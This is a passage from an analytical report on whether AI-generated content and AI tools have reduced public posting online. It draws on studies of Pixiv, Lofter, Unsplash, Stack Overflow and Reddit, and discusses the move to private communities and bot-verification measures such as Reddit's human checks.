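The creator term accounts for each person's usual pace. The series-and-month term accounts for the popularity of whatever they draw, since a new season of *Naruto* leads *Naruto* artists of both kinds to post more. With both accounted for, β measures the extra change in illustrators' uploads after the launch. The estimate was −0.107, and since e^−0.107 is about 0.899, their uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of the other artists.

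Fewer than 0.5% of established creators posted mostly AI-generated work after the launch, and newcomers produced most of the AI pictures. Illustrators who joined after the launch and relied on AI averaged 15 uploads a month, about ten times as many as established illustrators.

### Who cut back?

Uploads fell most among the most prolific illustrators. The top 1%, who had uploaded more than ten works a month, cut back by about 15%, and those between the median and the top 1% by roughly 7% to 10%. The less active half, who typically uploaded about one work a month, uploaded about 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches or details, but they call this speculative.

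The difference matters for the argument about participation, which is mostly about ordinary people. The ordinary users of Pixiv didn't withdraw.

The figures don't show that artists who sell their work left in larger numbers than others. Among illustrators who usually linked to a commercial site, such as one that sells subscriptions, uploads fell by 14.3% relative to commercial comic artists, compared with a fall of 9.4% among other illustrators. But commercial comic artists' uploads rose by about 12% compared with those of other comic artists. Measured against non-commercial comic artists, commercial illustrators' uploads fell by only about 4%, less than those of other illustrators. The generator may still have prevented a rise that commercial illustrators would otherwise have shared with commercial comic artists.

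The main estimate, 10.1%, measures how much people slowed down while they were still posting, and leaves out the uploads lost when people quit. Creators stay in the data only from the month of their first upload to the month of their last, so an illustrator who last posted in October 2022 drops out in November instead of counting as zero from then on. If illustrators also quit more often than comic artists, the total loss of uploads was larger.

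After the launch, about 109,000 illustrators who mostly worked without AI posted for the first time, along with 23,000 who mostly used it. It is unclear whether 109,000 is high or low without the usual number of newcomers for comparison. The 23,000 who mostly used AI also count as participants, and many of them may have had no way to make such pictures before.

### Lost attention and lost uploads

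Pixiv users bookmark works they like, and the site records when they do. After the launch, bookmarks per human-made illustration fell by about 30% relative to comics. This loss of attention is one reason creators might post less. Pixiv labels AI-generated works, but viewers still bookmarked them. Among works by established creators, AI-generated illustrations up to three months old got 63 bookmarks a month, and human-made ones got 75.

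If competition from AI caused the losses, they should be larger where there was more competition. Most works on Pixiv are fan art, so Kim and colleagues could compare artists who drew different series and games. For each series or game, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. A score of 0.5 means newcomers were adding one AI illustration for every two illustrations that people used to post.

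Bookmarks and uploads both fell more where the score was higher. A score of 0.5 rather than 0.1 went with a further fall of about 38% in bookmarks per post, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The same difference in score went with a further fall of about 6% in uploads, but chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong about 7 or 8 times in 100 (*p* = 0.075). There is good evidence that AI pictures drew attention away from human ones, but much weaker evidence that artists uploaded less because of it.

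Illustrators lost nearly a third of their bookmarks per post and cut their uploads by a tenth, a modest response even if lost attention explains the whole fall in uploads. Those whose usual tags attracted the most AI pictures adapted by using the worst-affected tags less, down from about 20% to 18%, and artists in the most crowded series began to draw from a wider range of series.

### Weak points in the comparison

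The method assumes that without the generator, illustrators' and comic artists' uploads would have moved together. They did for the eight months before the launch, which gives the assumption some support. Bookmarks for illustrations and comics, however, had already diverged shortly before the launch. Kim and colleagues think the cause was an unusually large fair for self-published comics in August 2022, since comic artists may have uploaded more to advertise their work. That is plausible, but the size of the bookmark loss is still less certain than the size of the upload loss.

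Comic artists are also an imperfect comparison group, because AI could have affected them too. If it discouraged some of them from posting, the true effect on illustrators was larger than 10.1%. If viewers who were tired of AI pictures turned to comics and encouraged comic artists to post more, the true effect was smaller.

Illustrators may also have posted less because they objected to AI itself. Someone who fears that a company will train the next generator on their drawings has a reason to stop uploading, even if they haven't lost any viewers. Illustrators had more cause to worry about this than comic artists, so comparing the two groups doesn't rule out this explanation. Illustrators could also have moved to another site, which the data don't cover.

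Finally, the analysis covers only the first six months. It stops in March 2023 because Pixiv restricted bulk uploads and changed its filters for AI works that May. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), a separate study of Pixiv, notes that users can hide all AI-generated works and that the site ranks them separately from human ones. These measures might reduce the loss of attention, so the 10.1% figure may not apply to Pixiv today.

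### A tool launched and a tool banned

Two Chinese platforms provide a test of whether artists react to a platform's apparent attitude toward them. In February 2023, the drawing community Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated art. Less than two weeks later, Lofter, a larger site for art, writing and photography, launched an AI tool that generated profile pictures. Its artists responded angrily, and Lofter withdrew the tool within days.

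In *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, Huang, Fu and Ghose compared each group of creators with people who had joined the same platform a few months earlier, at the same point in their membership. For example, they compared creators who were in their eleventh month on Lofter when the tool appeared with earlier members during their own eleventh month. This accounts for new members' tendency to lose interest over time.

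Uploads on Lofter fell by more than 15% and stayed down for at least six months, according to the Marketing Science Institute's research summary, *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026). Fewer people posted, too. In the first three months, the share of creators who uploaded anything in a given month was about 3 to 7 percentage points lower than expected from the comparison.

The tool was available for only a few days, so competition from it can't explain a decline that lasted six months. Huang and colleagues conclude that artists were reacting to what they inferred from the launch about the platform's plans. Only 7% of the complaints the researchers analysed concerned the tool's functions. The rest expressed wider worries about being replaced, the quality of AI art and copyright.

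On Graffiti Kingdom, uploads rose after the ban, even though the site had lost its AI-generated posts. The rise was much smaller than the fall on Lofter. It lasted about two months according to the summary, but in a later version of the analysis it was still present after six. A ban both removes AI competitors and shows support for human artists, so either or both could explain the rise.

The earlier members used for comparison reached their eleventh month when there was less AI art anywhere, so the general spread of AI in early 2023 could explain some of the fall on Lofter. But if AI art in general had been driving Chinese artists offline, uploads to Graffiti Kingdom should probably have fallen at least somewhat in the same months.

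Artists who used several platforms cut back more on Lofter than others did. Some may have posted their work elsewhere instead, perhaps on Graffiti Kingdom. Losing artists to a competitor is a serious problem for a platform, but those artists are still taking part in public.

### Photographs released for training

In August 2020, before AI-generated pictures were common, the stock photography site Unsplash released a set of 25,000 nature photographs that anyone could use to train commercial AI systems. This gave some of its photographers a reason to object to AI, because they received no payment and could opt out only by deleting their photos or accounts.

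Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, obtained the database query that Unsplash had used to choose pictures for its dataset. The query selected photos that editors had already featured and that software had confidently tagged as "nature", then stopped at 25,000. It took them in a nearly arbitrary order, so some photographers had eligible pictures that were left out. The researchers compared 3,754 such photographers with 8,298 who had at least one photo in the dataset.

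Before the release, photographers in the set uploaded about 2.9 photos a month. Afterwards, their monthly uploads fell by 1.1 photos more than the comparison group's, a difference equal to 38% of their earlier rate. The share who uploaded anything in a given month fell by about 7 percentage points from 26%. Few closed their accounts, and by May 2023 the two groups' closure rates differed by less than one percentage point.

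AI pictures can't have crowded these people out in 2020, because good image generators didn't exist. The obvious explanation is that they objected to the use of their work, although nobody asked them why. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a 2026 summary of the research, reports two more findings that support this. Uploads fell more sharply after August 2022, when image generators became widely available, and photographers in the set were three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service whose licence forbids AI training.

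The 38% may be too high, however. People with more eligible photos were more likely to have one selected, and those with a selected photo had been uploading about three photos a month, compared with one for the other group. If everyone's uploads had halved for an unrelated reason, the first group would have lost 1.5 photos a month and the second 0.5. The difference of 1 photo would have looked like an effect of the dataset, and it is close to the 1.1 in the study. Uploads in both groups had been fairly steady for the previous 18 months, so a gradual decline is unlikely to explain the result, but a later shock could.

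Peukert and colleagues checked the Instagram accounts of 1,084 of the photographers and found no matching drop in posting. The sample is small and leaves out the most active accounts, but the result suggests that the photographers withheld work from the site that had given it away and kept posting elsewhere.

The four cases isolate different causes, and none does so perfectly.

| Platform | What changed | Effect on uploads | Most likely cause | What else could explain it |
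|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixiv | An outside company launched an image generator | 10.1% fall | Competition for attention | Objection to AI training |
| Lofter | The platform launched its own generator, then withdrew it | More than 15% fall | The platform's stance | The general spread of AI art |
| Graffiti Kingdom | The platform banned AI art | Small rise | The platform's stance | Less competition |
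| Unsplash | The platform released photos for AI training | 38% fall | Objection to training | Differences between the groups |

The percentages don't show that objection to training is the strongest motive, because they may partly reflect which creators were studied. The Unsplash study covers photographers whom editors had featured, and on Pixiv the most productive artists cut back more than average. Kim and colleagues make the same point about earlier studies of prominent creators, in which uploads fell by 21% to 38%. One of those studies covered DeviantArt, an art site that introduced its own generator.

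Pixiv is the only one of these platforms where a flood of AI-generated posts probably caused people to post less, so it is the only direct test of premise 4. On Lofter and Unsplash, people posted less because of something each company did. Such actions could drive artists away even if no AI-generated posts appeared in anyone's feed.

All four cases also involve people who make art, often with an income or a reputation at stake. Someone who posts photographs of her garden for friends may not care that AI can generate better ones. No study of this kind covers the written posts on LinkedIn, where the AI share is highest. Wu and colleagues found that LinkedIn authors whose AI scores rose published more often, but they followed only people who kept posting, so they couldn't count those who stopped.

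### When a chatbot already has the answer

People may also post less because they now ask a chatbot instead of each other. Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, is a good place to look for this effect because ChatGPT can often fix faulty code in seconds.

Questions on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to research by del Rio-Chanona and others cited in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026). The paper also cites Burtch and others, who found that activity fell on Stack Overflow, with no comparable fall on Reddit, and attributed the difference to Reddit's stronger social ties. A programmer who asks why a loop never ends needs only a correct answer, but someone who posts about a divorce may want to hear from people who have been through one.

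This pattern fits substitution better than flooding. If AI posts had been driving people away, participation on Reddit should have fallen too, since some of its communities had a fair amount of AI text in 2023. The evidence isn't conclusive, because bad AI answers could also have discouraged people from asking on Stack Overflow. But people can now ask their questions elsewhere, which would explain Stack Overflow's decline even if AI posts drove no one away.

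Better detectors and labels might bring back people who left because of AI-generated posts, but they would not bring back programmers who are happy using ChatGPT instead.

### When AI sends people to Reddit

AI can also increase participation. In 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, short AI-written answers with links to sources, above its search results. The overviews often draw on Reddit threads, but Google doesn't let them cite communities devoted to adult material, which still appear in ordinary results. Zhang and colleagues used these communities as a comparison group for about 71,000 general ones, from January 2024 to July 2025.

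After AI Overviews expanded to six more countries in August 2024, general communities gained 12.6 comments a day relative to adult ones, or 12.0% of their earlier average of 105. The number of accounts commenting rose by 12.4%, so the gain came from more people commenting, not from regular users writing more. The effect on new posts was unclear. Readers who followed a link seem to have joined existing discussions and seldom started their own.

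The gain was more than twice as large in communities built around advice, opinions and personal experience as in those built around facts. A short summary can give the capital of France, but someone who wants to know what living in Paris is like may prefer to read the thread and ask a question. Another study, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that AI Overviews reduced page views by about 15% on Wikipedia, where the content is mostly factual.

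Then Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions on the search page. After its global launch in August 2025, most of the gain in experience-based communities disappeared.

| Type of community | Extra comments per day with AI Overviews | Extra comments per day after AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-based | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Experience-based | 17.2 | 4.6 |

The same company's AI therefore brought people to Reddit and then kept many of them away, while the AI share of Reddit's posts did not change. Changes in commenting are poor evidence of how AI-generated content affects participation unless researchers can rule out effects like these.

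More than a quarter of the estimated gain of 12.6 comments comes from a decline in the adult communities, which may have had its own causes. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the two kinds of community would otherwise have followed the same trend. In the researchers' own test, the gain was no longer statistically clear if departures from that assumption after the launch were more than about 30% as large as the biggest one before it. The count also includes automated comments, so some of the new commenters may not be people.

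### Is the public posting less?

These studies show what happened on particular sites, but the argument about withdrawal is usually about people in general. The best figures for that come from surveys.

Ofcom surveyed 7,533 adults in autumn 2025 and found that 49% of adult social media users in the UK actively posted, shared or commented, down from 61% in 2024. The fall may not be real, because Ofcom changed how it ran the survey between the two years and calls the trends indicative only.

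In the same survey, the share of people who explored new websites fell even further, from 70% to 56%. AI-generated posts on social media are an unlikely reason for that, so they may not explain the fall in posting either. The new method may have lowered both figures, or people may have become less active online in general. Since 89% of adult internet users are still on at least one social media platform, most of those who don't post are presumably still reading and watching.

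Ofcom links the fall in posting to people becoming more careful about what they leave online, and worry about old posts did rise. The people it interviewed also watched a wider range of things on YouTube, sometimes just as background. Its summary doesn't mention AI-generated posts as a reason for posting less, so the survey doesn't directly support premise 4. That isn't strong evidence against the idea, since people may not have been asked about it.

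American figures also suggest that people post less, but they are even harder to interpret. *Social media is becoming less social* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 Americans by Incogni, a company that charges to remove personal data from the web. In the survey, 55% said they posted less than five years earlier, which Hutchinson attributes to the pressure people feel when they post. Respondents had to remember how much they used to post, and some people post less simply because they are five years older. The result also doesn't show a net decline unless fewer people said they posted more.

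### Did the decline begin before generative AI?

Neither survey shows when the decline began. Ofcom's comparison starts in 2024, well after ChatGPT's release. Incogni's question goes back to 2021, more than a year before the release, but someone who cut back in 2021 would have given the same answer as someone who cut back in 2025.

People may have started retreating from public posting before AI content spread. Strickler was already comparing the public web to a dark forest in 2019, when AI-generated posts were rare. But his essay describes what he saw and doesn't count how many people had stopped posting.

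Low participation predates generative AI. Hutchinson cites 2019 Pew research in which 10% of Twitter's users wrote about 80% of the tweets, and a 2006 rule of thumb that about 90% of people on a collaborative site hardly contribute. So a feed that most people only read is not a sign that AI has silenced them. But these figures describe how unequal posting was at the time, not whether it was falling.

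Prolific users also make the surveys harder to apply to what people see. If a tenth of users write most of the posts, half of the others could stop posting with little effect on the total. A few prolific users leaving could remove a large part of the human content while barely changing the share of adults who post. Pixiv was closer to the second case, since its busiest illustrators cut back most.

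A better test would compare the number of people posting on LinkedIn and on Reddit, but only the Reddit half is available. In the general Reddit communities that Zhang and colleagues tracked, the average number of accounts commenting each day rose from 54 before the August 2024 expansion to 60 in the year after it. Some of those people came from Google, and some accounts may be automated. Still, public commenting grew on Reddit, a large platform with a low AI share, during much of the period in which Ofcom recorded a steep fall. That would fit premise 4 if the number of people posting on LinkedIn fell over the same months.

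## The move to small private communities

People began moving their conversations into private groups before AI-generated posts were common. AI may have sped up the move, but the available data don't separate its effect from older reasons, such as harassment and the fear that an old post will be used against its author. Premise 5, that people move from public posting to small private communities, plausibly describes what many people do, but there is much less support for the claim that AI caused it.

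### Which communities are private?

A community can limit who joins and who reads its posts. It can also show members every post in chronological order instead of letting an algorithm select posts. Many communities do only some of these things.

| Community | Who can enter? | Who can read? | Does an algorithm select posts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family group chat | People whom a member adds | Members | No |
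| Discord server with 50,000 members | Often anyone with an invitation link | Members, including people who join only to read | Mostly no, since channels show messages in order |
| Comments on a paid newsletter | Anyone who pays | Usually subscribers, depending on the writer's settings | Very little |
| Moderated public subreddit | Anyone with an account who follows the rules | Almost anyone | Yes, votes affect the order and Reddit recommends posts elsewhere |

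By every test, the family chat is private and the subreddit is not. The server on Discord, a chat service first used by video game players, is harder to classify. Nobody knows all 50,000 members, and if the invitation link is on a public website, a bot can join as easily as a person. The server is closed mainly to search engines. Determined strangers can still pay for the newsletter, but the fee makes automation expensive. At $5 a month per account, a spammer with 1,000 accounts would pay $5,000 a month.

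Size is a separate matter. A subreddit with 40 members is small and completely public.

### Two essays from May 2019

Strickler first compared the internet to a dark forest in an email to 500 people who knew him or had signed up for it. Metalabel's *The Dark Forest Collection* dates the email to 19 May 2019. The image comes from the novelist Liu Cixin, whose alien civilisations keep quiet so that others won't find and destroy them. In *The dark forest theory of the internet*, Strickler lists the web's predators as advertising, tracking, trolling and hype. He thought the 2016 American presidential election had taught people that tools they had considered harmless could be used as weapons.

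Yancey Strickler's examples of safer places online include newsletters, podcasts, Slack channels, private Instagram accounts and text groups. He calls them "non-indexed, non-optimized, and non-gamified", meaning that search engines don't list what people say there and nobody writes to please an algorithm or collect points. A contained audience limits both the damage from a bad joke and the reward for a good one. His category is broader than private communities, since anyone can listen to most podcasts.

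Venkatesh Rao replied on 24 May with a name for the same places, the "cozyweb". *The extended internet universe* describes a public web that runs on links to published pages, and a cozyweb where people copy text, pictures and screenshots from one chat into another. Group administrators can easily remove someone but have no good way to point an outsider to a particular message. Rao had watched these spaces grow for several years, and thought people's reasons for using them ranged from a liking for privacy and small groups to fear.

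Rao also proposed that an online space can't be free, open to the public, and good all at once. If AI-generated posts made free, open spaces worse, a community that wanted to stay good would have to charge for access or restrict who could join. But Rao didn't make that argument in 2019, and neither essay lists AI-generated posts among the reasons for leaving.

### How much do the dates prove?

Two writers described the retreat to private communities more than three years before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have started it, but it could have sped it up. Suppose 2% of users a year moved from public posting to private groups before 2022, and 5% a year afterwards. If the older reasons for moving stayed equally strong, something new would have to explain the extra 3 percentage points, and AI would be one candidate.

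The pandemic may also have contributed to the move. In his later essay, Rao says that COVID moved close relationships into private digital spaces and that remote work replaced office corridors with Slack. Politics could be a further cause, one that doesn't depend on AI-generated content. According to Belshaw in *Dark Forests rule everything around us*, Strickler now argues that authoritarian powers dominate the open networks, so people perform there and organise in private.

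The essays record what two well-connected writers noticed, so they can't supply the missing growth rates. Their dates are enough to show that AI-generated content didn't start the retreat, but they are little help in judging whether it has driven people away since 2022.

### What people do on Facebook and Instagram now

In November 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, lost a case accusing Meta of holding a monopoly over apps that connect friends and family. According to PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*, figures from the case showed that by that year people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. Short videos by strangers had come to dominate both apps.

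PPC Land describes these videos as recommended by artificial intelligence, which means the ranking software. People may have made nearly all of the videos.

The share of time people spend on friends' posts can also fall while the amount of time stays the same. Someone who spends 10 minutes a day on friends' posts and 10 on everything else spends 50% of their time on friends' posts. If they add 40 minutes of videos, that share drops to 17%.

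The case produced some evidence that people were posting less. Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, attributed the decline in friends' content mostly to users posting less to their feeds, not to Facebook's decisions, according to *FTC v. Meta*, The Verge's coverage of the trial. Meta had an interest in this argument, because an app that is no longer mainly about friends competes with TikTok and YouTube. Judge James Boasberg seems to have found it persuasive. *Meta wins monopoly trial, convinces judge that social networking is dead* reports that his ruling cited Meta's evidence that it had recommended more content from strangers as users became less willing to post publicly.

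During the trial, Boasberg also suggested that a separate tab for friends' posts could let Facebook show fewer of them in the main feed. Both explanations may be right. If a feed fills up with strangers' videos, people have less reason to post holiday photos there, and the company then needs more videos to replace them. Instagram added its short-video feature, Reels, in 2020 and Facebook followed in 2021, so this process could have begun without AI-generated content.

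None of these figures shows whether the sharing moved elsewhere. Someone who stops posting photographs on Facebook may send them to a family chat instead, or may stop sharing them.

Meta has long thought that people want to talk in private. In March 2019, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that private messaging, disappearing stories and small groups were the fastest-growing areas of online communication. He mentioned that intimacy appealed to people and that they were wary of leaving a permanent record. In November 2026, Meta launched Direct, a separate app for Instagram messages. *Meta launches messaging app for teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes it as almost identical to an app Meta launched in 2017. These launches are weak evidence of demand because they show what Meta hopes people will use, but Meta already had that hope five years before ChatGPT.

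Surveys could settle some of this, but there doesn't seem to be a good one that asks people why they moved to private groups. Ofcom's findings come closest, but they are about people's worry over old posts. A useful survey would let people give their reasons in their own words before it mentioned AI. No court figure, company statement or survey identifies AI-generated content as a separate reason for moving.

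### Invitations and moderators

Private groups give their members some protection from automated accounts. The simplest check is whether an existing member knows the newcomer. In a family group, for example, people would soon notice an account posing as a relative who doesn't exist.

Private communities disadvantage people who don't know any of the members. Someone who has just moved to a city or entered a profession may need the local group chat more than anyone already in it. Private communities also offer less protection from bots as they grow. If every member of a large server can invite others, one careless member can let in many bots by posting the invite link publicly.

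Moderators can admit strangers and remove those who behave like bots, but they need evidence of that behavior. Reddit introduced a setting that lets people hide their posting history. It protects someone who asks about an illness in one community and talks about work in another. In January 2025, moderators reported that bot farms were using it to conceal coordinated posting, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). One moderator suggested that accounts should be a year old before they could hide anything. This would make bot farms more expensive to run, but new human users would also be unable to hide their posting history for a year.

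### Artists who draw live

Chinese communities that commission drawings of anime-style characters have a more demanding test. Buyers there pay for an artist's skill and effort, so an artist who secretly uses AI has cheated them. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 people who had taken part in an "AI duidu", a bet that the artist can draw without AI. It usually goes like this:

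1. Someone accuses an artist of using AI, and either side proposes the bet.
2. The two agree on rules and usually deposit money with an intermediary, often two to three times the artist's normal price.
3. The artist draws a new picture on a livestream, typically for about two hours. The accuser often reveals the subject only after the stream begins, so that the artist can't prepare a generated picture.
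4. Recognised artists and experienced buyers compare the drawing with the disputed picture and vote on whether the artist used AI for the original.

In one case, 157 of 202 voters (78%) decided that the artist had used AI.

A livestreamed drawing test is evidence of what someone can draw, not of how they made an earlier picture. It works best when the accused draws much worse than the disputed picture suggests. A skilled artist who used AI to save time could pass, and an honest artist could fail because of nerves or because she normally works slowly and takes breaks. Some artists could also cheat with a stand-in or an off-camera reference image.

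Taking part went badly for the three accused artists in the study. One refused to film her hands and surroundings because she found filming them degrading, and drew for four hours after a full day's work. Another thought she would win if she finished the picture by hand, and learned only after losing that this had never been the rule. The third reported online abuse to the police. Voters also give up some privacy, since buyers often have to show payment records to qualify to vote.

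Accusers won most of the bets that reached a verdict. One interviewee estimated that only ten or twenty artists had ever cleared their names. Nobody knows the true origin of the pictures, so it is unclear whether accusers choose their targets well or voters are too ready to convict. Most interviewees still valued the practice, mainly because it deters people from using AI in secret.

These bets mostly take place on Xiaohongshu, a large public platform, and some accusers first saw the suspect pictures in its recommendation feed. These artists and buyers responded to lost trust by making it harder to pass off AI images as human work, rather than by retreating to private communities.

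### Reddit's checks for humans

Proof of personhood checks that a person is behind an account, ideally without revealing who they are. Reddit announced a limited version on 25 March 2026. Registered bots get an "App" label. If any other account behaves like a bot, Reddit may ask its owner to confirm that a human is there, and may restrict the account if the check fails. Reddit also removes about 100,000 spam and bot accounts a day, which PPC Land notes it was already doing before the announcement.

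Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, described three kinds of check.

| Check | What it can establish | What it costs people |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Somebody probably unlocked a device | Very little privacy, but they need a suitable device or password manager |
| Biometric service, such as World ID | A distinct person exists | They must trust a company with a scan of their body |
| Government ID | A person has an official document | They show their legal identity to a third party, and people without documents can't pass |

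A passkey is a secret key that a person keeps on a phone or in a password manager. The site sends a random number, the user unlocks the key with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the number. The site never receives the fingerprint. But one person could do this for a hundred accounts, which is why Huffman called it only a starting point. World ID deals with this by scanning people's eyes to check that nobody registers twice. Huffman prefers it to government ID, which Reddit plans to use only where the law requires it, as in Britain and Australia.

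Even the strictest of these checks can't stop someone from proving they are human and then letting software use the account. The checks also don't address people who post AI-generated content themselves. Huffman called AI-assisted writing annoying but part of how people will communicate, and left each community to make its own rules about it.

Even rare mistakes would affect many people on a site as large as Reddit. Rijo (2026) reports in *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years* that the site had 130.3 million daily visitors in the second quarter of 2026, of whom 77.7 million were not logged in. If Reddit wrongly challenged just 0.1% of the 52.6 million who were logged in, about 53,000 people would have to prove that they are human. One user described losing an Instagram account that the company had mistaken for a bot, even after she sent videos of herself. Others feared that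 hostile users would report people with unpopular opinions to trigger a check.

Several users said they would leave if Reddit made ID checks compulsory. According to Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026), Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian wrote that he didn't know how to sell face scans to the site's users. Checks meant to keep people talking in public could therefore drive some of them away, especially those who value anonymity most.

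### Why Digg closed

Digg, a link-sharing site launched in 2004, reopened to the public in January 2026 and went offline two months later. In Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), chief executive Justin Mezzell blamed an "unprecedented bot problem". Spammers noticed almost immediately that links from Digg still improved a page's Google ranking. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside services, but it still couldn't trust the site's votes and comments.

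Mezzell wrote in the same letter that Digg also failed because people are loyal to the communities they already have, and the company had underestimated how hard it would be to move them. Blaming bots is more flattering to a company than admitting its product lacked users, so the letter doesn't prove that Digg would have survived without bots.

The two problems probably made each other worse. If 20,000 bots join a site with 20,000 people, half of the accounts are bots. On a site with 50 million people, the same bots would be 0.04% of accounts. A small community open to everyone is therefore more vulnerable to bots than a large one, and being small helps only if the community can also control who joins.

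Digg is a clear case of automated accounts damaging a public community, but it is poor evidence for premise 5 because the letter doesn't mention anyone leaving for a private group.

### What people gain and lose

Someone who posts in a private group can usually expect real people to read and answer the post. In the earlier example, if half of the woman's ten replies were automated, the ten were worth only five. Six replies from a chat of a dozen friends would be worth more, and they would come from people she knows. This gain is plausible, but no study in this report measures whether people who move to private groups get more replies than before.

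Newcomers lose the most from the move to private groups. A person can read a public forum for months before deciding to join, but may never learn that a private group exists. Rao argues that outsiders can't understand a mature group even from leaked messages, because they lack its history and shared jokes. That seems overstated, since new members do learn the jokes, but they still need someone to let them in.

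Knowledge is also harder to find in private communities. If a programmer explains how to fix a fault on a public forum, strangers with the same fault can find the answer years later. On a Discord server, the explanation scrolls out of sight, and the next person has to ask the same question. Rao warned in 2019 that material in these spaces was hard to search and easily lost.

Even Reddit may become less open to readers. On 29 October 2026, Huffman announced that Reddit would become mainly a site for people who log in, beginning with tests outside the United States. His reasons were a better experience for users, the advertising business, safety regulation and control over Reddit's data. He said most unauthorised copying of that data happens through pages that people can read without an account. Rijo notes that Reddit hasn't said exactly which pages will stay open, although Huffman wants visitors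 from search engines to see the posts they clicked on.

Reddit sells access to its data to customers including OpenAI, so it has a commercial reason to stop others from copying posts for free. Demand for AI training text can therefore help close a public space even if people write every post in it. This is unlikely to be Reddit's only reason. Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit looks to move toward a logged-in experience*, reports that visits from search engines dropped significantly in the third quarter, so leaving the site open was already bringing in fewer readers.

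Private groups also escape outside scrutiny. A doctor may correct a false health claim in a public thread, but a family chat may not have a doctor in it. The measurements of AI share earlier in this report cover only public posts and pages, so they don't measure how much AI-generated content circulates in private groups.

Strickler himself had doubts about leaving. He had taken social apps off his phone and felt happier, but friends and relatives who would have liked to hear his family's news no longer heard it. He compared social media to a bowling league, which many people join more for the company than for the bowling. He also warned that if many people leave the big platforms, those who stay will have almost as large an audience to influence. The people who left will still be affected by the results. If they wrote their posts without AI, their departure also raises the share of AI-generated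 content that the remaining users see.

### AI inside the group chat

Private spaces are no longer free of AI. Appleton's *The Dark Forest and the Cozy Web* described them as places that bots and algorithms hadn't infiltrated yet. *Instagram adds AI songs to DMs* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Instagram users could generate songs with AI and send them to friends in direct messages, much like a paid feature on Snapchat. WhatsApp and Snapchat also have built-in chatbots.

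Members of a private group can still post AI-generated text. If someone pastes a chatbot's condolences into the family chat, relatives will know who sent the message but not that a chatbot wrote it. Bulk publishing is less of a danger in small groups because nobody earns money from views there. Much of the AI content may be welcome, such as a silly birthday song. Condolences are riskier, because people in the labelling experiments by Seeger and colleagues reacted worst to AI in emotional posts.

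AI assistants in group chats also weaken the privacy that many people joined for. An assistant has to receive a question to answer it, so unless the assistant runs on the phone itself, at least that part of the conversation goes to the company that operates the assistant.
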